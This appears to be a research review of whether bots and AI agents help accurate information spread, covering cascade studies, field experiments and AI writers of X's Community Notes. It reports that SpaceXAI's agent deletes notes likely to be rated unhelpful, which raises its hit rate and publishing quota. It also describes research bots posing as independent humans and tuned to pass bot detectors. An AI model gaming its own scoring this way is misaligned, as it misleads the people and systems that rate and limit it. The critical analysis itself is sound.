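Estimates of how much bots helped true news spread are therefore unreliable, and could be too high or too low. But it doesn't take a detector to show that bots can spread accurate information. @LastQuake is openly a bot, and people reposted its early alert about the Jakarta earthquake thousands of times.

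### Who retweeted whom

Another source of error affects the shape of the cascades. Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original tweet, even when the user had found the story through someone else's retweet, so the 2018 study had to infer the chain of retweets. If Carla retweeted Ana's story after Ben did, and she followed Ben but not Ana, the researchers assumed she got it from Ben.

*How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares the method that Vosoughi's team used with alternatives that make different assumptions about whom people copy. It measures the difference between two sets of results with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. In a series of comparisons of structural virality, the alternatives differed from one another by 0.02 to 0.12, while the team's method differed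 from two of them by 0.20 and 0.22.

For comparison, the difference in structural virality between true and false cascades in the 2018 study was 0.107. The figures come from different sets of cascades, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a choice of method can evidently matter as much as the effect researchers are looking for. Depth and breadth depend on the same inferred chains, but size doesn't, because the number of people who retweeted a story is the same whoever they got it from. The results for size are therefore the best evidence that the flagged accounts increased the reach of true news.

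Later studies have continued to compare true and false cascades. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examines how the speed and volume of sharing depend on a cascade's age and depth. Like most research that builds on the 2018 study, it is about why falsehoods go viral. Much less research has examined what the bots were doing in the true cascades.

### Automation is not a purpose

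Vosoughi's team didn't sort bots by purpose, and explicitly made no claims about the intent of the people who spread the stories. A bot in a true cascade might have been a news feed, a fan account or a spam bot that copied popular tweets to look normal. It might also have been a hostile account building a reputation, as the Russian accounts that posed as local news outlets may have been. The study shows that bots can spread true news, but not that there was a class of accounts devoted to doing so.

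This weakens the case for treating automation as evidence that a story is false. In the 2018 data, the detector flagged one account in ten in true cascades and one in seven in false ones, so a high bot score was a poor guide to whether a story was true. It is less of a problem for the security argument that hostile operators will share accurate content when it suits them. Supporters of a separate class for helpful bots can cite Xu and Sasahara's credible bots as candidates, but someone would still have to find out who ran them and why.

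The evidence is also old. The latest of these data sets ends in April 2021, before AI agents were writing large numbers of posts. The recent studies of Moltbook count harmful posts by AI agents, and Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov's 2026 study of Weibo's comment bot measures likes and comments. None of these studies repeats the comparison of how true and false news spread with and without automated accounts. To repeat it, researchers would need the kind of access Twitter gave Vosoughi's team, which had every public tweet since the site began and could keep those that users later deleted.

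Studying AI agents would also require different measures. The 2018 study counted retweets but left out replies and quotations, because a reply might agree or disagree with the story. Retweets captured much of what a scripted bot did if it mostly reposted things. But if an AI agent replied to a false claim with evidence and a correction, the study would have left that reply out of its cascades.

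## Experiments with bots built to inform or to help

Researchers who build their own bots know what the bots are for, whereas the cascade studies couldn't establish what a bot's operator wanted. If the researchers also choose at random who encounters the bots, they can attribute later differences between people to the bots. Several teams have run such experiments with well-meant bots, but most measured what people followed, liked or posted rather than what they learned.

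### Getting people to follow and share

In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) tried to interest Twitter users in news through the subjects they already tweeted about. They looked for people in the US who had tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle during one week in September 2022. They dropped the least and most active accounts, those with unusually few or many followers, and any with a Botometer score above 0.60, which left 28,457 users. They randomly assigned these users to receive replies from bots with women's names and photographs, replies from bots with men's, or no replies.

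From 19 January to 3 February 2023, 28 bots replied to these users' tweets, at most once a day per person. GPT-2 wrote only a remark about the tweet, such as a compliment to a baseball pitcher the user had mentioned. The researchers' program then added a link to the matching section of a news site and a suggestion to follow the outlet's account, both fixed in advance. Ad Fontes, an organisation that scores news sources, had rated all the outlets as highly reliable and low in partisan bias.

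The table compares users who received at least one reply with the control group.

| Outcome | Bots presented as women | Bots presented as men |
|---|---|---|
| News accounts followed | 0.75 more | 0.69 more |
| Liking news posts | Small increase (0.04 standard deviations) | No significant effect |
| Posting or reposting news | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Posting or reposting about politics | No significant effect | No significant effect |
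| Liking political posts | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Users had followed an average of 14 news accounts beforehand, and every effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. People could receive a reply only if they tweeted during the experiment, so this comparison relies on more than random assignment. The researchers weighted the groups to match on followers, accounts followed, tweets and likes. When they instead compared everyone they had assigned, only the "male" bots significantly increased follows and only the "female" bots significantly increased likes for news.

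The bots were meant to reach users with less interest in politics, but these users showed no significant change on any measure. Likes for news rose significantly only among users who had posted about politics more than five times in the data collected beforehand. The estimated rise in follows was also larger in this group, though not statistically significant. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but these results don't support the hope that sports fans would start following the news.

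The result for follows is also the least reliable, because Twitter's API had returned incomplete lists of the accounts people followed before the experiment. Askari and colleagues report in a footnote to their preprint that they had full lists for only 11,254 users, about 40 per cent of the sample. They excluded any of these users whose total had risen by at least half or by at least 200 accounts, or had fallen by more than a fifth.

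The treatment was also weak. During the two weeks, 6,477 users didn't tweet, and another 3,674 never used the researchers' keywords. If the three groups were alike in size and activity, about 12,200 people received the 28,211 replies, an average of between two and three each. The bots received only 241 answers. The experiment is good evidence that a couple of short replies from a stranger won't change someone's news habits, but poor evidence about what an AI agent could do in 2026 with a much better model and months of conversation.

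People may also need to hear something from several accounts before they pass it on. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, tested this idea with 39 Twitter bots built by students at the Technical University of Denmark. The bots posed as residents of the San Francisco area and had about 25,000 followers between them. In November and December 2014 they promoted eight new hashtags. #getyourflushot encouraged vaccination, #highfiveastranger encouraged friendliness, and others invited stories about Thanksgiving or Black Friday. Unlike the others, #BanksySF spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

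The researchers compared two models of how people decide to retweet. In simple contagion, a user sees each tweet with probability q, and each tweet seen has the same chance ρ of prompting a retweet. After N tweets, the probability that the user has retweeted is

P = 1 − (1 − ρq)ᴺ

If q is 0.2 and ρ is 0.05, ten tweets give a probability of about 9.6 per cent, whether they come from one account or from ten. In complex contagion, what matters is κ, the number of different accounts from which the user has seen the message:

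P = ρₗ + (ρₕ − ρₗ) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀)))

Here ρₗ and ρₕ are the lowest and highest probabilities, κ₀ is the number of accounts around which the probability rises fastest, and w sets how sharply it rises. Ten tweets from one account count as a single source.

The complex model fitted the retweets better for every value of q the researchers tried, even with a penalty for its extra parameters. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many. However, the bots all tried to attract the same users, and each user chose how many to follow back, so the number wasn't randomly assigned. Someone who follows back five strangers may also be more willing to retweet them.

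The result gives operators a reason to spread accurate information from several accounts. But the students had given each bot an invented personality, and the researchers routinely checked that BotOrNot classified the bots as human. Followers couldn't know that one team ran all 39. The method therefore relied on the false appearance of independent support that worries defenders of platforms, and the experiment can't show whether the method would have worked without that appearance. Several real organisations could achieve the same repetition honestly by posting the same flu advice.

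### Prompting people to interact

Weibo's CommentRobot shows that a bot can increase activity without providing any particular information. *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (INFORMS, 2025) reports on a study by Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov of more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts the bot commented on received 23 per cent more comments and 11 per cent more likes. Much of the discussion was between people rather than with the bot.

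Weibo chose which posts its bot commented on, so these figures come from statistical adjustment rather than random assignment. The researchers also ran a randomised online experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) describes three conditions: a post with no comment, a post with a comment from a person and a post with a comment from the bot. Both kinds of comment increased engagement, with no significant difference between them.

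The benefit was largely confined to the post the bot commented on. Gao and colleagues found that people who received a bot comment later wrote more posts related to the bot, but didn't post more overall. They also examined whether the comments were relevant, attractive and sociable, but a false comment can have all three qualities. Gao told Gies College of Business that a bot may be right 99 times out of 100, and a user who trusts it may not notice the one mistake.

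On Reddit, praise from openly automated accounts had almost no effect. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave awards worth a dollar each to relatively inexperienced users. Each award came either from an account that looked like an ordinary person's or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message with it praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control condition, the experiment had nine groups and covered 2,442 posts and comments.

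Over the next 12 hours, none of the awards led recipients to write significantly more than the control group. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words in total (p = 0.009) than the control group. Oda and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but they reported uncorrected p-values despite having planned to correct for the number of comparisons. With a simple correction for comparing eight kinds of award with the control group, a result would need a p-value below about 0.006 to be significant, so the backfire may be due to chance.

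Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the account openly labeled as a bot, but the experiment found hardly any other effect. An earlier Reddit experiment had found that awards did encourage people to contribute. It used anonymous awards and a larger sample for each condition, and Reddit has since overhauled its award system.

### Changing opinions and beliefs

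In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested the common hope that hearing from the other side will make voters less polarised. They surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week in October 2017. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The Democrats' bot retweeted conservative politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups, and the Republicans' bot retweeted liberal ones. Each bot retweeted 24 messages a day. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers also had the bots tweet a picture of an animal and delete it before each weekly survey, which asked participants to identify the animal.

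The researchers measured opinions with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. In the table, positive numbers are shifts towards conservative views.

| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the bot | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Those who followed it for the whole month | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Those who answered some questions about its tweets correctly | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Those who answered all the questions correctly | 0.60 | −0.14 |

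Republicans became more conservative after following a liberal bot, and all four results for them are statistically significant. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but none of the results for them is significant.

The first row is the safest guide, because most of the increase in the later rows comes from arithmetic rather than from closer attention producing a stronger reaction. To estimate the effect on people who complied, this kind of analysis essentially divides the effect on everyone by the share who complied. A stricter definition of compliance lowers that share and so raises the estimate. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans offered the bot answered every question, and dividing 0.12 by that share gives about 0.7, close to the 0.60 reported.

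Bail and colleagues don't know why Republicans reacted this way. They may have been reacting to seeing more political content of any kind, or to the views of politicians and commentators, which are more extreme than those of most voters. The source of the messages may matter, since *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). Hostility is a different outcome from policy views, so both results could be right.

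The bots also retweeted opinions, and Bail and colleagues say they didn't design the study to evaluate factual corrections. The results are a reason not to assume that a well-meant bot will have the intended effect, but they aren't evidence that accurate information backfires.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people came to believe true things. Between October and December 2024, 1,265 participants rated how far they believed political statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation. They then saw three responses to the same statement and could change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while in the treatment group one came from a bot running on GPT-4o-mini. The bot drew on news articles and adapted its argument to the participant's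 predicted tastes in news and rhetoric. Participants next chose three of six respondents to follow, then repeated the exercise twice with new statements.

Beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper reverses these figures, but the paper's text and other results support this reading.) People in the treatment group also followed participants with more accurate beliefs. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, not counting the bot, compared with 2.02 in the control group.

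About 70 per cent of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, which is less than the 87.5 per cent expected if participants had picked three of the six respondents at random in each round. About 38 per cent followed it in all three rounds, compared with 12.5 per cent under random choice, which is a better sign of interest. Participants may have kept their earlier choices, however, so the rounds weren't independent.

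Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about helpful bots. The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, so they tested its ability to persuade people rather than to find out the facts. The bot also replaced a participant who might have been wrong. A well-informed person in the same position might have done as much good, in which case the benefit came from accuracy rather than automation or personalisation. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could use a similar bot to spread falsehoods.

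In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checks written by language models also made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

### Helping a group coordinate

An agent can help people it never contacts. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes an experiment that recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of an online game. Each session had a network of 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two neighbours matched, and players earned more the sooner it did.

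The game is difficult because sensible individual choices can leave the group stuck. A player whose neighbours already use all three colours will clash with someone whatever they choose, so they pick the colour with the fewest clashes and keep it. If everyone does this, one clash may remain that no single player can remove. Someone then has to make a choice that briefly looks worse so that others will change colour.

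In most sessions three bots replaced three of the people. The bots normally chose the colour with the fewest clashes, but some picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or random positions. Only one of the nine combinations, bots with 10 per cent randomness and many neighbours, significantly improved on groups of people alone. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone, and their median time was 103.1 seconds, compared with 232.4 (p = 0.015).

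An overall test also found differences among the conditions (p = 0.024), and the researchers could see how the useful bots worked, so the one success in nine comparisons is less likely to be luck. Bots that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30 per cent randomness unsettled the whole network. Bots with 10 per cent randomness reduced both the number of clashes and how long the unresolvable ones lasted, even between people who weren't connected to any bot. In a further experiment with 340 people, the bots helped about as much when players knew about them.

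The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. This is a problem for any classification that relies on users' votes, because the bots' benefit showed only in the group's result, and a player next to one of the most useful bots would mainly have noticed its odd choices.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) later had bots intervene in people's choice of partners in a game about contributing to a common good. The experiments involved 1,024 people in 64 networks, some of which had no bots or had bots that used other strategies. Where bots intervened this way, cooperation rose from a baseline of 60.4 per cent to 79.4 per cent by the end. In both games the researchers had defined success in advance. People on a social platform have no such shared goal, and none of these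 bots had to convey facts.

### Purpose, reach and knowledge

An account with a benign purpose may not increase the reach of any content, and wider reach may not improve what people know. The experiments measured different parts of this process.

| Study | Purpose of the bot | Reach or activity | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askari and colleagues | Direct people to reliable news | Small rise in follows; no rise in reposts | Not measured |
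| Mønsted and colleagues | Study how mostly positive messages spread | Retweets depended on the number of sources | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Increase activity on Weibo | More likes and comments per post | Not measured |
| Oda and colleagues | Test whether awards encourage contributors | Little or no effect | Not measured |
| Bail and colleagues | Test exposure to opposing views | Not measured; participants were paid to follow | Opinions measured, not knowledge |
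| Proma and colleagues | Move beliefs towards the truth | Bot and better-informed people gained followers within the experiment | Beliefs became more accurate |
| Shirado and Christakis | Help a group solve a puzzle | Not applicable | Coordination measured, not knowledge |

Researchers chose what their bots were for, and that purpose is weak evidence of the bots' results. In the clearest case, *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums*, Sager, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) built bots to answer false claims about tanning and essential oils with advice from the American Academy of Dermatology. Their best model was at least 99.5 per cent accurate in tests. But they had labelled every post in the tanning and essential-oils forums as misinformation, so the model had learned to recognise a subject rather than a falsehood. It might have corrected someone who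 wrote "avoid tanning". The researchers never posted the replies on Reddit, so the bots had no known effect on anyone.

People's beliefs became more accurate only in controlled settings, where they had agreed to read what researchers showed them. The recent studies on live platforms don't show whether the same thing happens there. CommentRobot runs on a language model, but nobody tested what its readers learned. The Reddit bots sent fixed messages and offered no information. AI agents that write Community Notes correct claims on a live platform, but a note that raters find helpful may not have changed what readers believe.

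Bail's team came close to the missing experiment in 2017, when it randomly assigned people to a month of exposure to a bot and surveyed them before and after. The same design would measure all three outcomes if the bot were a labelled account that posted accurate information and the survey questions were about facts instead of policy. Access is now the main obstacle. Askari and colleagues write that changes to Twitter's API may have made experiments like theirs impossible. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe the large platforms' collaborations with outside researchers as rare and selective. They propose using open platforms such as Bluesky, where researchers can build and test their own feeds, apps and moderation services without the company's help.

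## AI agents that check and annotate posts on X

X runs the largest current programme in which AI agents supply accurate information on a social platform. Since September 2025, it has let outside developers run agents that write Community Notes. X's own AI assistant, Grok, also answers users who tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true. Unlike the bots in most of the experiments, these agents deal with whatever claims users are arguing about that day.

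The share of notes written by AI has grown quickly. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes that appeared each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that appeared in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### How an AI writer earns the right to publish

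*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for AI writers and the results so far. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and run both the programme and its largest AI writer, so they are assessing their own work.

An operator starts by registering an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The agent then requests posts from X and submits trial notes, which human raters don't see. It can publish once its 50 most recent notes pass three automatic checks:

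- **Links:** At least 95 per cent of the notes must have links that lead to a working page.
- **Abuse:** A classifier must judge at least 98 per cent of the notes to be free of harassment and abuse.
- **Opinion:** A second classifier, trained on earlier notes and their ratings, scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the weakest twentieth.

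None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note, and a false statement in neutral language can pass the third check.

Operators who finish the trial also rarely fail it. Of the 65 accounts that began, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and only 5 of the remaining 52 failed. Another 15 passed but never published anything, which leaves 32 that passed and published. Nineteen of those are still active.

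The stricter control comes afterwards, when human contributors rate the published notes. Each note ends up as helpful, unhelpful or undecided, and X uses the results to calculate the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all counted notes

X calculates an agent's hit rate for the past 14 days and for its last 100 notes, and takes the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for working on posts that few people see. X then uses the hit rate to set how many notes the agent may publish each day.

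| Hit rate | Daily quota |
|---|---|
| Below about 2% | 5 notes |
| 5% | 15 notes |
| 10% | 50 notes |
| 15% | 200 notes |
| 20% or more | 500 notes |

The quota rises in a straight line between these points. Suppose raters found 15 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 4 unhelpful, and haven't decided on the other 81. The hit rate is (15 − 4) / 100, or 11 per cent, so the quota is 50 + 3,000 × (0.11 − 0.10) = 80 notes a day.

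Other rules can lower the quota. A writer may not publish more notes a day than five times its daily average for the past 30 days, so an agent that has averaged ten notes a day would get 50 rather than 80. If at least three of the last five notes with a verdict were unhelpful, the quota drops to five a day. If at least eight of the last ten were, it drops to two.

An AI writer that performed like the average human contributor would be limited to the minimum of five notes a day. Among human notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters found 10.4 per cent helpful and 9.0 per cent unhelpful, which gives a hit rate of about 1.4 per cent.

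A good record also gives an agent more posts to choose from. X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that something may be wrong, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. Every writer can use the smallest feed, which has about 428 posts a day. The largest has about 24,400 a day, most of which don't need a note. It is open only to writers whose helpful notes outnumbered their unhelpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days.

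Agents can improve their hit rate by deleting their own notes. SpaceXAI's agent checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save raters' time, but it also improves the agent's hit rate, because a deleted note stays in the total and never becomes an unhelpful note that X would subtract. If the writer in the example had written the same notes but deleted the four unhelpful ones early enough, its hit rate would have been 15 per cent and its quota 200 notes a day instead of 80.

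These rules amount to a separate class for helpful agents, which X can apply without guessing anyone's motives. X defines the class by a role, writing notes, and tells raters which notes come from AI. How much each agent may do depends on its record. An operator with a political agenda could join, but the agent's quota would stay small unless raters who usually disagree kept approving of its notes.

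### What the raters' approval measures

An agent's record is therefore only as good as the ratings behind it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the central part of the scoring system, which predicts how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Ratings are 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 1 (helpful). The term μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The product fᵤfₙ represents approval that comes from the rater and the note sharing a point of view. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note only if this score is at least 0.40. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that approval and the score stays low.

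The system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. If r̄ is the average approval left over after the other terms, and k is the number of ratings, then

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with an average of 0.6 would score 0.32 after 10 ratings and 0.41 after 20. The raters think equally well of it in both cases, but X displays it only in the second. Scoring notes lower when they have few ratings protects the system against small groups who vote together, but it also leaves many good notes undecided. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met the main scorer's other conditions, and calculated that about a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. Many will never get enough ratings, because new ones tend to stop coming within days.

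As a result, X displays only about 9 per cent of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Laprevotte argues that choosing notes, rather than writing them, is now the main bottleneck. More AI writers won't help much if they compete for the same volunteers' attention.

Approval across political divides is probably related to accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of authoritative sources. No comparable figure exists for AI-written notes in general, and the results below mostly show whether raters liked them.

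### SpaceXAI's Community Writer

Most AI-written notes come from Community Writer, SpaceXAI's own open-source agent. Miller and colleagues write that Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same trial and quota as everyone else's agents.

The agent works in four stages. A first model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, using information such as how fast a post is spreading and whether its author has received notes before. Two versions of Grok then research the post, and draft notes unless the post seems accurate or they can't find good sources. A set of filters rejects weak drafts. One filter compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, so that a note saying a photo is old must link to a page that shows the same photo. After a note is published, the deletion model monitors its ratings.

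Few posts pass every stage. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The first model passed 116,649, the writing models drafted notes for 76,787, and the filters let the agent publish on 8,981. Raters found a note helpful on 946 posts, or about one in every 720 from the feed.

Across all feeds, the Community Writer made up these shares of activity on Community Notes in June:

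| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Helpful notes | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings received | 22% |

The agent used relatively few ratings, partly because it deletes failing notes, which then stop collecting ratings. Notes that turned out helpful received 29 per cent of all ratings on the agent's notes, compared with 17 per cent for the best human writers.

The number of helpful notes X displays per day, from people and AI combined, rose by 86.0 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. This compares two dates, so other changes to X could explain part of the rise.

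Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to what people write. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent had notes only from people. They take the first figure as a sign that human contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some of those contributors might have written a note if the agent hadn't proposed one first. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time.

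Their own figures suggest that AI notes have partly replaced human ones. If the Community Writer still produced 52 per cent of helpful notes in September, all other writers produced about 89 per cent of the earlier daily number (0.48 × 1.86). Some of those writers are also AI agents, so the number of helpful notes from people would have fallen by more than a tenth. The cause could be competition from AI or a loss of interest that would have happened anyway.

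The programme also depends on a small number of operators. Indicator describes the leading AI contributors as anonymous and argues that the languages and topics they cover reflect biases in their design. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and a co-author of the SpaceXAI paper, told Indicator that the growing number of displayed AI notes shows that people value them. Both claims can be true, since raters can approve or reject notes but do not control which ones the agents write.

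### Evaluations from outside the company

Li and Bakker (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The agent used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The evaluation is independent of SpaceXAI, but Li and Bakker were testing their own agent.

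Based on user ratings, 13.07 per cent of the AI's notes were classed as helpful, compared with 18.02 per cent of human notes. These rates are not directly comparable, because X at that time offered AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring system lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

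Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, adjusting for each rater's political leaning. Raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18.

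AI notes have a small advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71.0 per cent of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 per cent of the comparisons and the human note in 13.2 per cent.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2 per cent against 51.2 per cent) and complained less often about argumentative or biased language in them. Among critical ratings, they ticked "incorrect" about equally often for both. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in sourcing and tone rather than in greater accuracy.

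The agent's main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. Critical raters gave this reason for 36.6 per cent of AI notes and 25.7 per cent of human ones, on average. This often happened when the agent mistook a joke, satire or personal opinion for a factual claim. The agent also had little advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it had no specialised tools to detect.

A different measure favours AI more strongly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers seven months of public data and excludes notes that raters never decided on. Of the rest, raters found 88.8 per cent of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 per cent of human notes. The exclusion avoids blaming writers for a shortage of raters. However, writers can raise their score by deleting bad notes before they get a verdict, so the measure is a poor way to compare agents that delete notes with people who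 don't.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The revisions made notes more helpful, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful.

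Yet only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. This was probably partly because fewer people rated them. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision also loses the earlier ratings, and only about 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so they may also have been harder to write about.

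### Grok as a fact-checker

Grok checks a post only when a user replies to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?". The answer appears publicly below the post, and no raters approve it first.

*@Grok Is This True?* counts about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If users are choosing the bot they expect to agree with, even an accurate bot may mostly reach supporters of one party.

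In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from March to May 2025, and classed 17.8 per cent as requests to verify something. Grok's median reply time was 2.68 minutes. When a post received a helpful Community Note, the note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. For 85.7 per cent of these posts, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

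Grok replies quickly, but few people see its replies. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, so most answers probably mattered only to the person who asked and a few others in the thread. Community Notes are slower but appear under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read them. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. The notes in that research were from before AI writers joined, and the research measured sharing rather than belief.

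Grok's accuracy is hard to measure because professionals often disagree with one another. In a later version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues (2026), three professional fact-checkers judged 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

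Grok-3 agreed with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with each other, so this result doesn't mean that it had an error rate of 42 per cent. By the same reasoning, the fact-checkers would have an error rate of about 41 per cent. But the experts disagreed too often for the test to establish that Grok is reliable. Grok-3 is also no longer a current model.

Most of Grok's answers also lack a source that readers can check. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, only 30.4 per cent of answers included a link or named a source. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave no basis for the verdict. Community Notes writers, by contrast, have to include a source. The 29 professionals interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw AI note writers as support for their work but not a replacement.

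### When an AI fact-check is wrong

An honest agent can do harm with a proposed note that X never displays. In October 2025, the American broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd at that month's "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the top contributors to Community Notes, proposed a note saying the video was from 2017. The BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, confirmed that the video was genuine and recent.

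Raters never approved the note, so the system worked as designed. But contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread, helping to create a false claim before the agent acknowledged its mistake. CJR reports that the screenshots were the basis for a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz, and that people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

The trial's three checks would do little to prevent this kind of error, because a note with the wrong date can have a working link, polite language and no opinions. The Community Writer's screenshot filter is a better defence, but other operators don't have to use one. CJR also found AI drafts that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or said his presidency had ended in 2021, apparently because the agents didn't know about his second term. Raters kept those notes from appearing too.

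DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, measured how mistaken verdicts affect people's beliefs. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT-3.5, and some also saw fact-checks written by people. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

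ChatGPT was much better with false headlines than with true ones:

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took the lack of a clear rejection as mild support. The first result is based on four headlines and the second on two, so the exact size of both effects is uncertain.

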